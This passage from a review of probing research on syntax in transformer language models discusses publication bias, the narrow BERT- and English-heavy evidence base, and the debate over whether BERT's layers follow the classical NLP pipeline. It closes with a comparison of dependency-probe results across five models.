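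On BLiMP, models that use context on both sides of a word scored about nine points higher than autoregressive models, after adjusting for the amount of training data. The two types did not differ significantly in the collection of 113 languages.

Probes did about equally well on all grammatical phenomena, but the models' predictions were much better for some phenomena than for others. If probe scores measured how well models handle a phenomenon, they should have varied with the quality of the predictions. The reviewers take the mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' finding that probe scores barely predicted grammatical skill.

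### Why 85% is not a replication rate

The 85% is the share of studies that reported success, each by its own standard. It is not a replication rate, which researchers would measure by repeating the same test on new models or data and counting how often the original result returned. Some of the studies may have used strict controls and others none. Controls matter a great deal because a probe can find many of a sentence's syntactic links even in an untrained network.

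Journals and conferences also favour positive findings, which can raise the figure considerably. Suppose researchers ran 200 experiments and recovered syntax in half of them. If they published 90 of the successes and 20 of the failures, 82% of the published experiments would be positive.

The reviewers could not pool the measurements. The mechanistic studies alone used more than 80 methods, and sorting them by method and phenomenon left too few comparable studies in each group. The reviewers therefore relied on each study's conclusions. They concluded that, even allowing for publication bias, transformers encode a non-trivial amount of syntax. The evidence supports that, but it is not enough to estimate how likely a particular head or layer is to have the same role in another model.

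### A narrow base

| Coverage | Share |
|---|---|
| Results from BERT | 30% |
| Results from BERT and its variants | 58% |
| Articles that test only English | 69% |
| Articles that include English | 91% |
| Studies that compare autoregressive models with models that see both sides | 13% |
| Studies that use interventions | 19% |

The many results from BERT are not fully independent, because most researchers download the same few trained copies. A peculiarity of one training run could therefore appear in many studies. Agreement between these studies shows that a finding is robust to changes in method, but the finding might not hold if BERT were retrained with another seed.

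Coverage of the 113 languages is also thinner than it looks, since a single study supplied 77% of the collection's scores for agreement and similar features. Because 81% of the studies only observe their models, most of the evidence concerns what researchers can read from a model rather than what the model uses.

The number of studies probing models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, and recent work mostly examines autoregressive models. The only models above 1 billion parameters that the reviewed studies tested on BLiMP were autoregressive, so these studies can't show whether the advantage of seeing context on both sides of a word persists at that size.

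### BERT's layers and the classical pipeline

Older language software often labelled parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, found names, assigned semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally resolved coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that the information for these tasks appears in BERT's layers in the same order.

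They trained probes for eight tasks and located each task in two ways. In one, a probe received a weighted average of all layers and learned the weights, from which they calculated the average layer it used. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If S(ℓ) is the score with all layers up to ℓ, then

Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

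For example, suppose a probe scores 60% on the word vectors that enter a four-layer model, and adding the layers one by one raises this to 80%, 90%, 90% and 100%. The gains are 20, 10, 0 and 10 points, and the expected layer is (20 + 20 + 0 + 40) / 40 = 2.

The order of the stages held only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role was clear, the reverse of the usual order. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and noted that it covered a single type of model.

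*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found roughly the same order in Dutch, testing four tasks with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. The most useful layers came earlier in the multilingual model. Part-of-speech information also had no single location. Probes recognised nouns well from early layers, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers.

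Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results but disputed what they meant. For several tasks, the expected layer rose with the distance between the words involved. A task can therefore seem to belong to a higher layer because its test examples span longer distances. The following invented figures show how this can reverse the order of two tasks.

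| Examples | Expected layer, dependencies | Expected layer, names |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3 |
| Long | 6 | 7 |
| Average with 80% long dependencies and 10% long names | 5.2 | 3.4 |

The averages rest on the assumption that BERT's layers improve the scores for short and long examples equally. Names come before dependencies in the averages, even though dependencies come first at both lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues produced the same reversal in BERT-base by combining dependencies that spanned at least nine words with names that spanned three to five. By changing the mix of lengths, they could put seven of the tasks in 196 different orders. Some of these orders require extreme mixes that ordinary text would not contain, but a ranking of tasks clearly needs a control for length.

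Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated at 0.93 with the order of the classical pipeline, but the average layer calculated from the learned weights correlated at only 0.32, which was not significant. They also argue that the expected layer is misleading when a task has no clear location. If the gains were spread evenly over BERT-large's 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though no layer contributed more than any other. The gains for the semantic tasks were widely spread, which may be why these tasks ranked higher. In six of the eight tasks, the largest gain came from the first layer.

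Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns which layers and words to draw on for each sentence. They applied it to ten other tasks, grouped from lowest to highest level into surface properties (such as sentence length), syntax and semantics. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relationship, to measure whether higher-level tasks drew on higher layers. The correlation was 0.503 for all ten tasks but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. The most useful layer also varied between sentences and between random seeds of the probe. They concluded that the pipeline claim is "at best, inconclusive".

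Three of the five semantic tasks in their second test concern tense and the number of the subject or object, which the researchers agree arguably belong to grammar. The test could therefore fail to separate syntax from semantics even if BERT kept them in different layers. The researchers also infer importance from the probe's attention weights, a disputed practice. The objection about widely spread gains is stronger because it does not depend on either choice.

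The 337 studies in the review include both the original study and this challenge. Both found linguistic information in BERT, so their disagreement about where it is would not show up in a count of positive results.

Work on newer models supports part of the original idea. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They compared sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also compared paraphrases, which share a meaning but differ in form. Their similarity score is 0 for unrelated sets of vectors and 1 if every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both sets.

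When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by its last few tokens in order, sentences with matching grammar had similarity scores above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the middle layers almost to the end. Similarity in meaning therefore emerged later, but no separate syntactic stage ended before it did. Acevedo and colleagues regard this as partial confirmation of the pipeline and found similar patterns in Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The high grammatical similarity in the first layers is weak evidence of parsing, because many words reveal their part of speech without any context. Tenney and colleagues could identify 89% of parts of speech from the vectors that enter BERT.

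*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports a similar change across layers in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, without training any probes. In early layers, the vectors that tended to repel others mostly belonged to function words such as "the", and this pattern faded in deeper layers. This is evidence that early layers separate classes of words, but only weak evidence about what later layers do with meaning.

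### Five models compared relation by relation

In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues compared three bidirectional models (BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT) and two autoregressive ones (GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B) on the same treebank with the same kind of structural probe. Such comparisons are rare in the review. They scored each of 42 dependency relations by the share of its links that the probe recovered.

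They then used regression to find which properties of a relation predict its score. These included the average distance between the linked words, on a logarithmic scale, and the variety of governing words. Variety was measured in bits, with similar words counting as partly the same, so one more bit corresponds to twice as many equally common, unrelated governing words. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, show the predicted change in a relation's score when the other factors stay the same.

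| Model | All links recovered | Depth of the best point | If distances double | If variety rises by one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5% | 63% | −17.5 points | −8.2 points |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 78.8% | 75% | −15.7 points | −6.7 points |
| ModernBERT | 76.2% | 66% | −15.0 points | −5.6 points |
| GPT-2 | 77.6% | 63% | −15.1 points | −7.6 points |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3% | 29% | −13.4 points | −6.9 points |

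Distance and variety lowered the scores by similar amounts in all five models. Together with the variation in distance within each relation, they explained 61–75% of the differences between relations. The best layer was less consistent across models. It was less than a third of the way through GPT-J but three quarters of the way through DeBERTa, so "the middle layers" is at most a rough guide to where syntax will be easiest to read in a new model.

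Several differences between relations also recurred. Among the subjects, objects and other complements that the researchers compared in every model, the probe was most reliable for clauses that follow a preposition, as in "after losing her watch". It was least reliable for clauses used as subjects, though the development data contained only 15 of these. Scores for ordinary subjects and direct objects were similar and fell between the two.

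On average, scores fell steeply as the distance between linked words grew to a few words, then levelled off. This helps explain why relations of similar frequency can have such different scores. At least 90% of verb particles, such as "up" in "gave up", stand next to their verb, while covering the same share of adverbial clauses requires links of up to 17 words.

However, the effect of distance varies widely between relations, so the average trend is a poor guide to some of them. In BERT, the scores for negation and auxiliaries fell almost exactly in line with the logarithm of distance. For clauses such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", distance made almost no difference.

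The effect of distance disappeared in the RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences, but the probe recovered only 9.3% of that model's links, so distance could not have lowered the scores much. This control is therefore weak evidence about how word order creates the pattern in the other models.

The study trained one probe at each point and used one trained copy of each model, so its results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. It also covered only English, whose word order is fairly strict. The researchers suggest repeating it in languages with freer word order, where distance may matter less.
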